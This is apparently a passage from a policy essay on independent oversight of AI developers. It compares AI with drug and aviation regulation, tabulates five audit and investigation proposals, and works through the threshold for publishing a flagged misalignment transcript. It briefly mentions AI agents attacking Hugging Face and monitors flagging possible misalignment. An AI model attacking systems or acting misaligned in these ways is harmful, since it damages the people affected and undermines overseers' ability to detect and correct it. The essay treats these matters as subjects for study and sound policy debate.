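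A drug does little harm to the public while it is still in the laboratory, but an AI model can do harm before it is released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check before release would not have prevented the attack. A drug also stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model at any time. Even a powerful regulator does not guarantee that products are monitored after approval. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding that only 9% of the AI-based medical tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring once they are in use.

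Inspectors in other industries also have more settled standards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* finds that AI, unlike nuclear energy, has no universally recognised framework for thorough and secure outside assessments. Giving AI evaluators the power to order corrections would be risky if they could not agree on what counts as a fault.

An investigator who can rerun an AI model could test an explanation directly, whereas aviation investigators cannot put the same crew through the same flight again. Anthropic restarted its models from the middle of an incident and observed what they did when it changed the evidence. The power to preserve and run the model, which the investigators at OpenAI lacked, might therefore be more useful than the power to demand documents.

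### Where the proposals disagree

The five roles do not depend equally on the five premises.

| Proposal | Developers miss failures | Developers do not reliably publish | Outsiders can prove failures | Publication helps | Gains exceed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement | Needed | Not needed | Needed only where developers lack skills or want a check | Not needed, if developers act on private advice | Each developer judges for itself |
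| Graded audits | Needed | Needed | Needed for whole companies as well as models | Needed, largely through customers, investors and insurers | Needed, with false assurance the main cost |
| Licensed verification | Needed | Needed | Needed for set requirements | Needed, through buyers, courts or regulators | Needed, including the risk of industry influence |
| Root-cause investigation | Needed for causes | Needed for full accounts of serious incidents | Needed for causes as well as events | Needed | Needed only after serious incidents |
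| Investigation board | Needed for causes | Needed, and developers must also be unwilling to give enough access | Needed for causes as well as events | Needed, through someone who can act on recommendations | Needed, including the costs of compulsion |

Better evidence could settle many of these disputes. Comparing developers' lists of failures with outsiders' would show how much each side misses, and repeating old tests would show how many published flaws still exist. If developers found nearly all failures and published them promptly, the case for compulsory investigations would be much weaker. If outsiders could rarely identify causes even with full access, an investigation board could add little beyond a better record of events.

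Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. People differ on whether the public is entitled to know about a failure that harmed nobody, and on how much a company's secrets should count against disclosure. They also differ on who should judge incomplete evidence. The Frontier Model Forum leaves this to developers, while Arnold and Llerena would give it to a public body.

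The false-alarm example, where a transcript flagged once had a 32% chance of showing real misalignment, shows how the two kinds of dispute differ. Someone who thinks staying silent about a real case is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm should publish once the chance of a real case exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait until it exceeds 50%. Even if both accepted the 32% figure, the first would publish immediately and the other would wait for the second check.
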